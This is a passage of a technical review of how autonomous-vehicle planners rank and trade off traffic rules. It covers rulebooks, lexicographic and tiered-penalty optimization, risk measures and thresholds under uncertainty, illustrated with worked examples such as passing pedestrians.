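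In the third scenario, this meant stopping behind a parked vehicle. The researchers thought that might be undesirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort, and the car went around with scores of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. But stopping is better under their own priorities, because it violates only the lowest class. If the car should go around, overriding the planner by hand hides a problem with the priorities, which need to change, for example by adding the blockage rule that Censi and colleagues rank above lane keeping.

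The method strictly limits which classes the car may violate, but not how much it may violate them. When it relaxes several classes, their slacks enter the same objective function, with larger weights for higher classes, so a slightly larger violation of a higher class can be optimal if it reduces the violation of a lower class enough. The objective also measures slack in the barrier condition rather than the rule's own violation metric, and balances that slack against control effort.

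A suitable trajectory may exist even when an attempt to find one is infeasible. The disks and the barrier conditions exclude some compliant trajectories, and solving one time step at a time can lead the car into a position with no solution. The planner may then relax a rule unnecessarily.

The number of attempts can also grow quickly, since twelve classes have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. If each attempt takes 50 programs of 0.01 seconds each, trying them all takes about 34 minutes. Running attempts in parallel would help, and in the three scenarios the second attempt succeeded. But the search takes longest when the car has to violate its most important rules, which is also when it has the least time.

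### The pass-or-fail test

The same procedure can judge an existing trajectory. If the candidate violates no rule, it passes. Otherwise, the planner finds the highest class that the candidate violates and searches for a better trajectory by relaxing only that class and those below it. If it finds one, the candidate fails.

The researchers drew a candidate by hand for each scenario, and all three failed:

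| Scenario | Candidate's violations | Violations of the better trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
| 2 | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, moving-vehicle clearance 0.22, lane keeping 0.23 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| 3 | Moving-vehicle clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.025 | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

In the third scenario, the candidate fails because of a clearance violation of 0.01, although the trajectory that beats it is far slower and leaves the lane slightly more. This result follows from strict priority, as intended, but the test can be harsh. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* acknowledges that even a slightly better alternative causes a failure, and suggests a "provisional pass" that would lead to further investigation.

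A failure is stronger evidence than a pass because it comes with a specific better trajectory that engineers can inspect, whereas a pass only means that the planner didn't find one. The test also compares only the highest class that each trajectory violates, so a candidate that minimizes an unavoidable lane violation can pass even if it drives needlessly slowly.

### A reward that preserves ranks

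Trying up to 2ᴺ sets of rules takes too long for a planner that has to run continuously. In 2022, Veer and colleagues replaced this search with a single reward. The reward adds an amount for each rule the trajectory satisfies, and that amount exceeds the total for all lower-priority rules. Maximizing the reward once gives the best achievable set of satisfied rules.

The exact reward jumps whenever a trajectory crosses from violating a rule to satisfying it, and is almost flat elsewhere. This gives little guidance to an optimizer that follows slopes, so the planner replaces each jump with a *sigmoid*, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The smoothed reward is usable but no longer has the guarantee. Suppose there are two rules, with the settings the paper uses to illustrate its reward. Each rule's margin is positive if the trajectory satisfies that rule.

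| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the higher rule | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Margin on the lower rule | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact reward | 3.80 | 2.26 |
| Smoothed reward | 2.08 | 3.97 |

When trajectory x barely satisfies the higher-priority rule and trajectory y barely violates it, the exact reward ranks x first. The smoothed reward gives both about half the credit for that rule, so y can rank first by scoring better on the lower-priority rule. A steeper smoothing curve narrows the range of margins where this can happen but makes the slopes harder to use.

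The smoothed reward also has many local maxima, where no small change to the trajectory raises the reward but a different maneuver would. The planner therefore works in two stages. It first divides the trajectory into five intervals and tries every sequence of six controls, each of which pairs one of two accelerations with one of three steering angles. This gives 6⁵ = 7,776 trajectories. A graphics processor generates them and picks the one with the highest reward in less than 0.04 seconds. An optimizer then refines that trajectory in ten steps.

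Four of the six test scenarios used the same six rules on a road with a stationary vehicle ahead:

| Situation | Rule the planner gave up |
|---|---|
| Too fast to stop, gap in the next lane | Don't cross the dashed line |
| Too fast to stop, next lane occupied | Don't cross the solid line |
| Slow enough to stop, next lane occupied | Drive at 2 m/s or more |
| Enough room to pass within the lane | None |

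The other two added a stop-sign rule at an intersection. The car stopped for a second, then waited for a crossing vehicle if it was near and went first if it was far away. On a desktop computer, planning took an average of 0.091 to 0.094 seconds on the road and about 0.105 seconds at the intersection, with a maximum of 0.133 seconds.

The planner chose the right rule to violate in every scenario without being retuned. But the test ran each scenario only once and assumed perfect predictions of the other vehicles' movements. The results are therefore stronger evidence of the planner's speed on small problems than of its reliability in traffic.

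### Lexicographic Descent

The reward of Veer and colleagues discards most information about how bad a violation is. The usual way to keep that information is *preemptive* optimization. The planner minimizes the violation of the most important rule, adds a constraint that holds it at that minimum, and repeats this for each remaining rule in order of priority. If the planner solves every problem exactly, the result is the lexicographic optimum.

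In traffic, solvers usually find only a local solution. The first problem might have two good solutions, braking behind an obstacle or going around it, and the solver returns one without taking the lower-priority rules into account. The later problems can adjust that maneuver but may not be able to switch to the other.

Penlington and colleagues propose Lexicographic Descent, which keeps all the rules in one sum and changes the weights as the solver runs:

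F(x, k) = r₀(x) + w₁(k)·r₁(x) + w₂(k)·r₂(x) + …

Here r₀ is the most important rule and k counts the updates. All the weights shrink toward zero, each faster than the one before it. Suppose trajectory x scores 0.10 on r₀ and 1 on the next rule, while trajectory y scores 0.11 and 0. The sum wrongly favors y while w₁ is above 0.01 and correctly favors x once w₁ falls below 0.01. The sum eventually ranks every pair of trajectories correctly, but no single k is large enough for all pairs.

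Under assumptions about smoothness and the solver, the method provably converges to the *stationary points* of the top rule, where no small permitted change reduces violation of that rule at a noticeable rate. Such a point may be only a local minimum, and the proof does not cover how well the trajectory satisfies the lower rules. Preemptive optimization has the same guarantee.

How fast the weights shrink matters a great deal. In a test with two variables between −2 and 2, the rules are

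r₀ = (x₂² − 1)² and r₁ = (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 2)².

The top rule is zero along two lines, x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and the best point is (1, 1). Penlington and colleagues set w₁(k) = 1/λ(k) and ran a million solver steps from each of 10,000 random starting points.

| λ(k) | Runs that reached the best point |
|---|---|
| 1.1ᵏ | 2.5% |
| 1 + 0.1k | 73.5% |
| (k + 1)^(1/4) | 100% |

On either line, only the lower rule can move the solver, and its push is proportional to w₁. With the first schedule, the weights from k = 1 onward add up to 10, so the solver can cover only a limited distance however long it runs. For the other two schedules, the sum grows without bound, but with the second, some runs still settled on the wrong line before they could cross the ridge between the lines.

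The driving tests used five rules: collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arriving on time and lane keeping. They ran in 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic from Waymo, a robotaxi company. The planner looked 4 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.1 seconds. Both methods got 480 solver steps per plan, so the test compares them at equal numbers of steps, not equal computing time.

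The two methods tied in 117 scenarios, to within 0.001 on each rule. Lexicographic Descent had lower average violations on all five rules, but a few scenarios account for most of the difference. In two of them, the preemptive planner left the road and stopped.

The second test had 15 variants of a situation in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Changing lanes violates lane keeping but improves arrival time, which ranks higher. The preemptive planner stayed behind the vehicle every time. Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 variants and did better than the preemptive planner in 13. In the other two, it briefly exceeded the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder.

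The average violations give a different picture:

| Rule, highest first | Lexicographic Descent | Preemptive |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.0038 | 0.000056 |
| Correct carriageway | 0.051 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0.00035 | 0 |
| Arrival | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Lane keeping | 0.25 | 0.026 |

If the priorities apply to these averages, the preemptive planner ranks higher because it does better on collisions. Under a strict order, thirteen faster arrivals don't make up for more collision risk. The right comparison depends on whether we should apply a rulebook to each trip or to a whole policy.

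The weights in the driving tests are also far from the limit at which the method enforces strict priority. After k updates, each rule counts (k + 1)^(1/8) times as much as the next. This ratio is about 2.2 after 480 updates, and the collision rule counts only 22 times as much as lane keeping. Reaching a ratio of 100 would take 10¹⁶ updates. The planner in these tests was therefore minimizing a weighted sum with moderate weights, which may explain part of its success.

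### Predictive control with tiered penalties

Hajieghrary and colleagues' real-time planner uses *model predictive control*. It plans 3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, carries out the first step and plans again. Limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints, while nine families of rules are soft constraints in four tiers. The planner favors the higher tiers, but Hajieghrary and colleagues do not claim that it gives them strict priority.

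| Tier | Rule families | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, road boundary | 10⁸ |
| Regulation | Speed limit, traffic lights, route | 10⁵ |
| Comfort | Braking, jerk, sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Distance to other vehicles | 1 |

At each step, all the rules in a tier share one slack, and the penalty is the weight times the square of the slack. Squaring makes the tiers less separate than the weights suggest. A factor of 1,000 between weights means a factor of only √1,000 ≈ 32 between slacks with the same penalty. For example, 10 m/s of speeding at one time step has the same penalty as a safety slack of 0.32. The collision rule compares squared distances and normally requires 3 meters between centers, so this slack lets the vehicles get about 5 centimeters closer. The road-boundary rule uses plain meters, so the same slack lets the car go 32 centimeters too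 far.

Sharing one slack among the rules in a tier creates another loophole. The route rule tolerates a deviation of 2 meters from the reference path. If the car is 6 meters away, the regulation tier already has a slack of 4, so the car can also exceed the speed limit by 4 m/s at that step without further penalty. A separate slack for each rule would prevent this, but Hajieghrary and colleagues share them to keep the problem small, with 120 slacks in all.

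The tiers also differ from the catalogue of 25 rules used to evaluate the planner. The planner ranks following distance below comfort, the reverse of the catalogue's order. A low weight is sensible because the planner's version of the rule is crude and reacts to vehicles in any direction. Twelve of the 25 rules, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, have no counterpart in the planner.

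In 150 simulated scenarios, again based on Waymo recordings, the planner usually ran fast enough for ten plans per second:

| Time per plan | No time limit | 90 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 28.4 ms | 28.5 ms |
| Mean | 77.6 ms | 39.6 ms |
| 99th percentile | 1,080 ms | 96 ms |
| Maximum | 5,740 ms | 104 ms |

The solver reached the limit in 11.9 percent of plans and returned its best attempt. That attempt can violate the laws of motion, and in the worst case it placed the car 15.5 meters from where its controls would take it. The planner therefore keeps only the controls and uses the vehicle model to calculate the car's next position. In the runs without a time limit, 0.58 percent of plans failed and the car braked gently instead. All these times come from a workstation, and even there the 104-millisecond maximum exceeds the interval between plans.

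Across the 16 safety and regulatory rules, the planner complied at 93.6 percent of time steps on average, compared with 93.7 percent for the recorded human drivers and 91.8 and 91.5 percent for two simpler planners. But compliance fell for some rules, by 2.9 percentage points for staying off non-traversable surfaces, 2.3 for the speed limit and 2.1 for staying on the drivable surface. These losses occurred mainly where the car was far from the recorded path, which is also where the shared slack lets it speed without penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues, however, attribute the losses to the car recovering in difficult scenes.

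According to its log, the planner relaxed the collision constraint at 2.5 percent of steps, the road boundary at 4.9 percent, the speed limit at 1.6 percent and the route at about 17 percent.

Separating the tiers appears to help. The average gap to the human drivers on the 16 rules was 0.04 percentage points with the tiers, 0.91 with every weight at 10⁴ and 1.03 with every weight at 10⁸. Raising all the weights equally widened the gap slightly, so the improvement comes from the order of the tiers.

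### Intervals and sampled trajectories

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* keeps strict priority between rules in a single objective function by first grouping each rule's violation scores into numbered intervals, with 0 for full compliance. The designer can give the intervals different widths, so that 0.5 and 1 km/h over the limit count as equal while 10 km/h counts as much worse.

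Each rule then gets its own group of binary digits in the total cost, with the most important rule's digits on the left. In the paper's example, where a car meets a broken-down vehicle, the collision rule needs one digit, the progress rule three and the lane-keeping rule two.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
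| Passes, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Passes, strays further | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane, little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

A lower-priority rule can't affect the digits of a higher-priority one, so the cost preserves the lexicographic order of the interval numbers. Twelve rules, each with five violation intervals, need 36 binary digits, which a double-precision number can hold without rounding.

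The first two trajectories in the table stray equally far over the line, so standard robustness gives them the same score on lane keeping. The planner uses a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration. A weight balances size against duration within a single rule and doesn't affect the priorities between rules.

Because the total cost jumps from one whole number to another, the planner samples trajectories instead of following the cost's slope. It varies its current plan at random, computes the cost of each variation, and moves the plan toward those with lower cost. It repeats this with smaller and smaller variations, then returns the lowest-cost trajectory it sampled. In one set of tests, it used 20 rounds, with 400 samples in the first and 250 in the last. The cost preserves the rules' strict priority when comparing any two sampled trajectories, but with finitely many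 samples, the planner may miss the best trajectory.

Like any rounding, the intervals can let a lower rule override a small difference on a higher one. The researchers measured this effect on a system simple enough to calculate the exact optimum with and without intervals. It had one position, eight time steps and eight rules, each of which bounded the position at one step.

In one example with five intervals per rule, the solution violated the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third. The excess violation averaged 0.9 per rule, with intervals covering scores up to 10. Over 10,000 random cases, the average excess fell as the number of intervals grew. In the example, giving more intervals to the higher-priority rules worked better than dividing them evenly when there were fewer than 40 in total (five per rule), but an even division worked better from 40 onward.

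## Rulebooks when outcomes are uncertain

A car has to commit to a trajectory before it knows what other road users will do. The rulebook of Censi and colleagues ranks realizations, which include everyone's completed movements, so it can be used to evaluate a drive afterward but not directly to choose a trajectory. Planning only for the most likely future ignores the futures that matter most for safety, because the most likely future seldom contains an accident. The car's choice can also change what happens. For example, a pedestrian may start to cross because the car slows down.

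In March 2026, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, proposed an extension for this problem in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*. It uses a set of *scenarios*, each with a probability. A scenario describes what the other road users are like, such as how attentive or impatient they are. Their movements also depend on the car's trajectory, so the same pedestrian can wait for one trajectory and step out for another. A function E(τ, ω) gives the road users' movements for each car trajectory τ and scenario ω.

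A trajectory then has a separate violation score on rule r in each scenario. A *risk measure* ρ turns these scores and their probabilities into one number. The designer also gives the rule a threshold γ, the largest risk that counts as acceptable. The value of the new rule is the risk above the threshold:

r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0),

where r_τ is the uncertain score. Each rule can have its own measure and threshold.

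### Four risk measures

Suppose a violation score is 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02. Four common measures summarize it as follows, with α = 0.95 for the last two:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average weighted by probability | E[f] | 2.8 |
| Worst case | Largest possible score | max f | 100 |
| Value at risk (VaR) | Smallest level that the score stays within with probability at least α | min{d : Pr(f ≤ d) ≥ α} | 10 |
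| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average over the worst 1 − α of cases | min over β of β + E[max(f − β, 0)] / (1 − α) | 46 |

Here, the worst 5 percent of cases have a value of 100 for 2 percentage points and 10 for the other 3, so CVaR is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 46. Some papers label the same measure by the tail size, 0.05, instead of by α.

The expected value can hide a rare disaster behind many harmless cases, while the worst case can let a rare disaster outweigh them all. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) write in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage." VaR lies between these extremes but does not measure how bad the tail is. If the score of 100 became 1,000, VaR would still be 10, while CVaR would rise to 406. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which ranking by VaR favors a controller with a 20 percent chance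 of scoring ten billion over one that never scores above 3, because the first controller's VaR is 0.01 lower.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* requires only that a risk measure be *monotonic*, meaning that if one trajectory scores no higher than another in every scenario, its risk must be no higher. All four measures are monotonic, but adding the variance to the average, a common practice in robotics, is not. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with equally likely penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one with penalties of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The average plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so the second is rated less risky because its penalties vary less, even though they are at least as high in every scenario.

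The scale on which a rule scores violations also starts to matter. Suppose one trajectory has a 1 percent chance of a collision at 20 meters per second, and another has a 2.5 percent chance of one at 10. The first has the lower expected impact speed (0.2 against 0.25) but the higher expected squared speed (4 against 2.5). Squaring a rule's final score never changes the ranking when outcomes are known. It also leaves the ranking unchanged under the worst case and VaR if the designer squares the threshold too, but it can change the ranking under the expected value or CVaR.

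Replanning can also make a planner reject a plan that it would accept whatever it learned next. Suppose a planner accepts a CVaR of at most 4 at α = 0.5, and will soon learn which of two equally likely situations it is in. In one, the cost is certain to be 4. In the other, it is 8 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. The worst half of cases averages 4 in either situation, so the planner will accept the plan once it knows which one it is in. Before it knows, the worst half of all cases averages 5, so it rejects the plan. Majumdar and Pavone avoid such reversals by applying a risk measure step by step, from the end of the plan back to the present, though they concede that the result is harder to interpret.

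### Why the result is again a rulebook

Each new rule gives every car trajectory a non-negative number, which is all that the definition of a rule requires. The new rules keep the priorities of the old ones, so they form a rulebook on the car's trajectories and, by the earlier proof, preferences can't cycle. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could publish an ordinary rulebook for judging completed drives, and that developers could add measures and thresholds to it for planning.

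However, the two rulebooks can disagree in an uncomfortable way. Suppose rule 1 ranks above rule 2, and there are two possible scenarios:

| | x: rule 1, rule 2 | y: rule 1, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0, 100 | 1, 0 |
| Scenario B | 5, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Worst case for each rule | 5, 100 | 5, 1 |

Trajectory x is better than trajectory y in scenario A because of rule 1, and in scenario B because of rule 2. But if both rules use the worst case with a threshold of zero, y ranks higher. A car that followed this ranking would choose y, but a regulator who judged the drive afterward would prefer x whichever scenario occurred. This happens because the measure summarizes each rule separately, and the summary omits rule 1's advantage in scenario A.

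Expected values with zero thresholds avoid this in a totally ordered rulebook. If x is better in every scenario, it never does worse on the top rule, so its expected score on that rule is no higher. If the expected scores tie, the scores must be equal in every scenario with positive probability, and the same argument applies to the next rule.

*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) instead compares policies for partially ordered goals using stochastic orderings, which rank whole probability distributions over outcomes without first reducing each goal to a risk number. The designer still has to choose among the paper's three orderings, which can favor different policies.

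### Passing a group of pedestrians

The main example in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* has a car traveling at 15 meters per second (54 km/h) on a two-lane road. A group of pedestrians is on the sidewalk 25 meters ahead. The car can keep its speed, brake gently at 1 meter per second squared, brake hard at 4.5 to a complete stop, or keep its speed and move 1 meter out of its lane. There are four scenarios:

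| Scenario | Probability | Maneuvers for which someone enters the road |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on the sidewalk | 0.98 | None |
| Someone stumbles or steps out regardless | 0.001 | All four |
| Someone crosses if the car slows at all | 0.009 | Gentle and hard braking |
| Someone crosses if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 0.01 | Hard braking |

The probability that someone enters the road is therefore 0.001 if the car keeps its speed or swerves, 0.010 if it brakes gently and 0.020 if it brakes hard.

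Avoiding collisions has the highest priority, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort are at the bottom and incomparable with each other. The maneuvers have these violations:

| Rule | Keep speed | Brake gently | Brake hard | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, if someone enters (impact speed squared) | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping (m outside lane) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traffic flow (m/s below the limit) | 0 | 1.77 | 15 | 0 |
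| Discomfort (excess braking squared) | 0 | 0 | 12.25 | 0 |

If nobody enters, the collision score is zero for every maneuver, and the other three scores are the same in all scenarios. Braking gently over 25 meters reduces the squared speed from 225 to 225 − 2 × 1 × 25 = 175, so the car would hit the pedestrians at 13.2 meters per second. Hard braking stops the car in 225 / (2 × 4.5) = 25 meters, exactly at the pedestrians, with no allowance for reaction time or a wet road.

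Hard braking and swerving have zero collision risk under every measure. The other two maneuvers compare as follows:

| Collision risk | Keep speed | Brake gently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |
| VaR | 0 for α up to 0.999, then 225 | 0 for α up to 0.99, then 175 |
| CVaR | 0.225 / (1 − α) for α up to 0.999, then 225 | 1.75 / (1 − α) for α up to 0.99, then 175 |

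Gentle braking makes the expected severity almost eight times as high. It lowers the severity of a collision by 22 percent but makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians think the car is yielding. A planner that assumed a fixed collision probability of 0.001 would calculate an expected severity of 0.175 for gentle braking and wrongly conclude that it reduced the risk.

### How each maneuver can win

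The choice depends on the collision rule's measure and threshold. With the other three thresholds at zero, the best maneuvers are:

| Measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Best maneuver |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Below 0.225 | Brake hard |
| Expected value | 0.225 or more | Keep speed |
| VaR with α up to 0.999 | Zero or more | Keep speed |
| CVaR with α = 0.99 | Below 22.5 | Brake hard |
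| CVaR with α = 0.99 | 22.5 or more | Keep speed |
| Worst case, VaR with α above 0.999, or CVaR with α of 0.999 or more | Below 175 | Brake hard |
| The same three measures | From 175 to just below 225 | Brake gently |
| The same three measures | 225 or more | Keep speed |

Using VaR with α = 0.999 and a threshold of zero is the same as accepting any collision probability up to 0.001. Engineers call such a limit a *chance constraint*.

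If the designer raises the lane-keeping threshold to 1 meter or more, swerving violates no rule. It then beats hard or gentle braking wherever one of them would have won, and ties with keeping speed elsewhere. But swerving looks free of collision risk only because the example has no rule about oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn took the idea from an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

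Gentle braking is optimal only if the collision threshold is at least 175. At any lower threshold, including zero, hard braking ranks higher whatever the value of α, because it has no excess risk on collisions or lane keeping, while gentle braking has excess collision risk. The threshold must also be low enough to rule out keeping speed. The paper gives this range for the worst case and VaR. For CVaR, it gives only the condition that α must exceed 174.775/175, or about 0.9987, and leaves the threshold implicit. At α = 0.9988, for example, keeping speed has a CVaR of 187.5, so the threshold must be at least 175 and below 187.5.

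A threshold of 175 is hard to defend because it allows hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h in the worst cases but not at 54. Slowing down a little near pedestrians still seems reasonable, but mainly because a driver who has slowed can brake harder if someone steps out. The example excludes this by fixing each trajectory in advance. The case for gentle braking might be much stronger if the planner compared *policies*, which let the car react to what it sees.

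### What an optimal trajectory guarantees

The March paper calls a trajectory *safe* if its excess risk is zero on every rule. Every safe trajectory is optimal, because excess risk cannot be negative. Any unsafe trajectory is strictly worse than a safe one, so if a safe trajectory exists, the optimal trajectories are exactly the safe ones.

The term "safe" can be misleading, because under the chance constraint above it includes keeping speed, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone at 54 km/h, but excludes hard braking, which is uncomfortable and holds up traffic. All "safe" trajectories also tie, so a rulebook with generous thresholds on every rule does not rank the safest of them above the others.

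Another proposition extends the earlier result on compensating advantages to uncertain outcomes. If trajectory x is optimal but trajectory y has less excess risk on some rule, x must have less excess risk on another rule that does not rank below the first. On that other rule, y must do worse than x in scenarios with positive total probability, because otherwise monotonicity would make y's risk no higher than x's.

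Wongpiromsarn uses this to explain how gentle braking can be optimal even though keeping speed is better for traffic flow. If someone steps out regardless of what the car does, which has a probability of 0.001, gentle braking makes the impact slower. But it is nine times as likely that someone crosses only because the car slows, and then gentle braking causes a collision that would not otherwise happen. The explanation is correct but weak, because the proposition requires only that the advantage be possible, however unlikely or small.

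A stronger proposition covers individual scenarios. If y does better than an optimal x on some rule in one scenario, at least one of these holds: such scenarios have zero total probability, x is already within the threshold on that rule, or y does worse with positive probability on a rule that does not rank below it. The proposition requires a *strictly* monotonic measure, whose value falls whenever the score falls with positive probability and the score never rises. Of the four measures, only the expected value meets this condition. The worst case, for instance, gives equally likely scores of 1 and 10 the same risk as 2 and 10, so a trajectory with the second pair can be optimal without any compensating advantage over one with the first.

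### Thresholds and tiny differences in risk

When outcomes are known, trajectories in ordinary driving usually tie at zero on the safety rules, so lower rules decide between them. Uncertainty removes most of those ties, because almost any trajectory past a pedestrian has some small probability of a collision. A trajectory with an expected severity of 0.0030 would then rank above one with 0.0031, however uncomfortable or slow the first was. Treating expected severities below a threshold of 0.01 as zero restores the tie and lets the lower rules decide.

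Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that any theory with strict priorities faces three unattractive options when it is uncertain whether an act violates the higher priority. If any probability of a violation rules the act out, almost everything is forbidden. If only certainty rules it out, the priority almost never applies. A threshold between the two can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both, because their combined risk exceeds the threshold.

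A limit on collision probability means little unless it comes with a distance or a length of time. Suppose the limit is 0.001 per plan, and a car passes two groups of pedestrians with an independent collision risk of 0.0008 each. A planner that looks three seconds ahead evaluates one group at a time and accepts both passes. A planner that looks six seconds ahead evaluates both groups together, calculates a risk of about 0.0016 and rejects the plan. A limit for each plan also doesn't by itself limit the risk over a car's lifetime. Over a thousand independent passes, each with a risk of 0.001, the chance of at least one collision is 63 percent.

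In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) replies that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations when combined with tools from decision theory. For a rulebook, the problem seems manageable if someone sets an overall limit and divides it among the car's decisions.

The harder objection is that thresholds move the ethical choice into a number, so a public debate about priorities alone would miss it. In the pedestrian example, human safety always has the highest priority, but whether the car stops or drives past at full speed depends on whether the threshold for expected severity is above or below 0.225.

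Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a similar number, a maximum acceptable risk, and defend making it explicit. They define risk as the probability of a collision times its estimated harm, and allow their planner to exceed the maximum only if it has no other option. They note that speed limits already imply such thresholds, and think society should decide the level. They take the safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand considerably more safety from automated cars.

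Stating the threshold is better than hiding it among the weights of a cost function, but it doesn't by itself determine how safe the car is, because the threshold applies to the planner's estimate of risk. If the true probability of someone stepping out is 0.002 and the prediction model's estimate is 0.001, a threshold of 0.225 allows twice the risk that the public agreed to. Anyone who regulates the threshold would also have to check the predictions.

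The two methods also differ when risk is below the acceptable maximum. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues still weighs risk against comfort and speed. A risk-aware rulebook ignores the risk, so a car would accept an expected severity of 0.22 instead of 0.01 for a slightly smoother ride. A designer can reduce this problem by combining comfort and the remaining collision risk in one lower-priority rule, but must then choose weights for them.

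As with known outcomes, thresholds stop helping when no trajectory can meet them. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative called *slack*, which limits how much worse a result may be than the best achievable value, for example at most 20 percent slower than the fastest route. Slack still works when every option is bad, but it can't be a rule in a rulebook because it depends on which options are available, and a rule has to score each trajectory on its own.

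### Why ordinary search has trouble with thresholds

The March paper says that existing planning algorithms for rulebooks carry over to risk-aware ones if the measure is the expected value and violations add up along the trajectory. With a threshold above zero, this isn't quite enough. Suppose collision risk has a threshold of 0.5 and ranks above comfort, and two paths lead to a point M:

| Path to M | Risk so far | Discomfort |
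|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |

Both paths are within the threshold at M, so a search that compares excess risk there keeps B because it is more comfortable. If the rest of the route adds a risk of 0.3, B ends at 0.6 and exceeds the threshold, while A would have ended at 0.4. Comparing total risk instead would keep A, which is the wrong choice if the rest of the route adds only 0.1. The search has to keep both paths or record how much of the permitted risk each has used.

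The same difficulty affects reinforcement learning. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) ranked a car's objectives and capped the value of each at a threshold, so improving a high-ranked objective past its threshold added nothing. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports that methods of this kind perform very poorly in most cases, because the values they are meant to learn depend on earlier events, not only on the current state.

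### The branch-and-bound algorithm

In September 2026, Wongpiromsarn proposed a method that avoids the problem by evaluating complete policies. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* represents a policy as a list of numbers, such as the points that determine the shape of a curve. The algorithm treats each risk calculation as a black box that returns the risk of any given policy but provides no formula for it.

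It does need a limit on how quickly the risk can change, called a *Lipschitz constant* L. Two policies a distance s apart can differ in risk by at most L × s. Evaluating the risk at the center of a region therefore bounds the risk throughout the region. If every policy in the region is within distance ρ₀ of the center, every policy's risk is within L × ρ₀ of the risk at the center.

Suppose a policy is a single setting between 0 and 4, L is 2 and the risk threshold is 3.5. The search might go as follows:

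| Interval | Risk at center | Possible range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 5 | 1 to 9 | Split |
| 0 to 2 | 6 | 4 to 8 | Discard |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 1 to 5 | Split |
| 2 to 3 | 4 | 3 to 5 | Still undecided |
| 3 to 4 | 2 | 1 to 3 | Acceptable throughout |

The algorithm has now proved that every setting from 3 to 4 is acceptable and every setting from 0 to 2 is not. It can keep splitting the undecided interval or use the next rule to choose among the settings that remain. When a rule's threshold is attainable, the search therefore filters the settings available to the next rule.

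If no setting meets the threshold, the algorithm looks for the one that exceeds it by the least. Suppose the threshold in the example is 0.5 instead, and the best setting found is 3.5, with an excess of 1.5. Settings from 2 to 3 have an excess of at least 2.5, so the algorithm discards that interval. Settings from 3 to 4 could have an excess as low as 0.5. The *certified gap* is the difference between the best excess found and the lowest one still possible. Here it is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so no other setting can lower the excess by more than 1.

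The algorithm handles one rule at a time, starting with the highest priority, and can stop whenever its time runs out. It then returns a single policy, with a gap for each rule. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* proves that the gaps are valid for any amount of computation. It also proves that they shrink to zero with more computation if the initial boxes exactly cover the permitted policies and the search samples them well enough.

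Each gap compares the policy with the best one that survived the higher rules, and the true optimum may not be among the survivors. Suppose policies A and B have excess risks of 0.10 and 0.11 on the top rule and 5 and 0 on the second. If the search has found only B when time runs out on the top rule, it keeps every policy with an excess of up to 0.11, including A. On the second rule, B has an excess of zero, so the search keeps only policies with zero excess and removes A, the true optimum. The paper states that the surviving set always contains the exact optimum, but after the first rule this is guaranteed only if the search solved the higher rules exactly. The error can't arise at a rule whose threshold the search has met, because the gap for that rule is then zero.

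### The synthetic and highway-merging tests

The synthetic test had one rule and two settings, x and y, each between −1 and 1. The risk was

½(½ − x)² + (y − x²)²,

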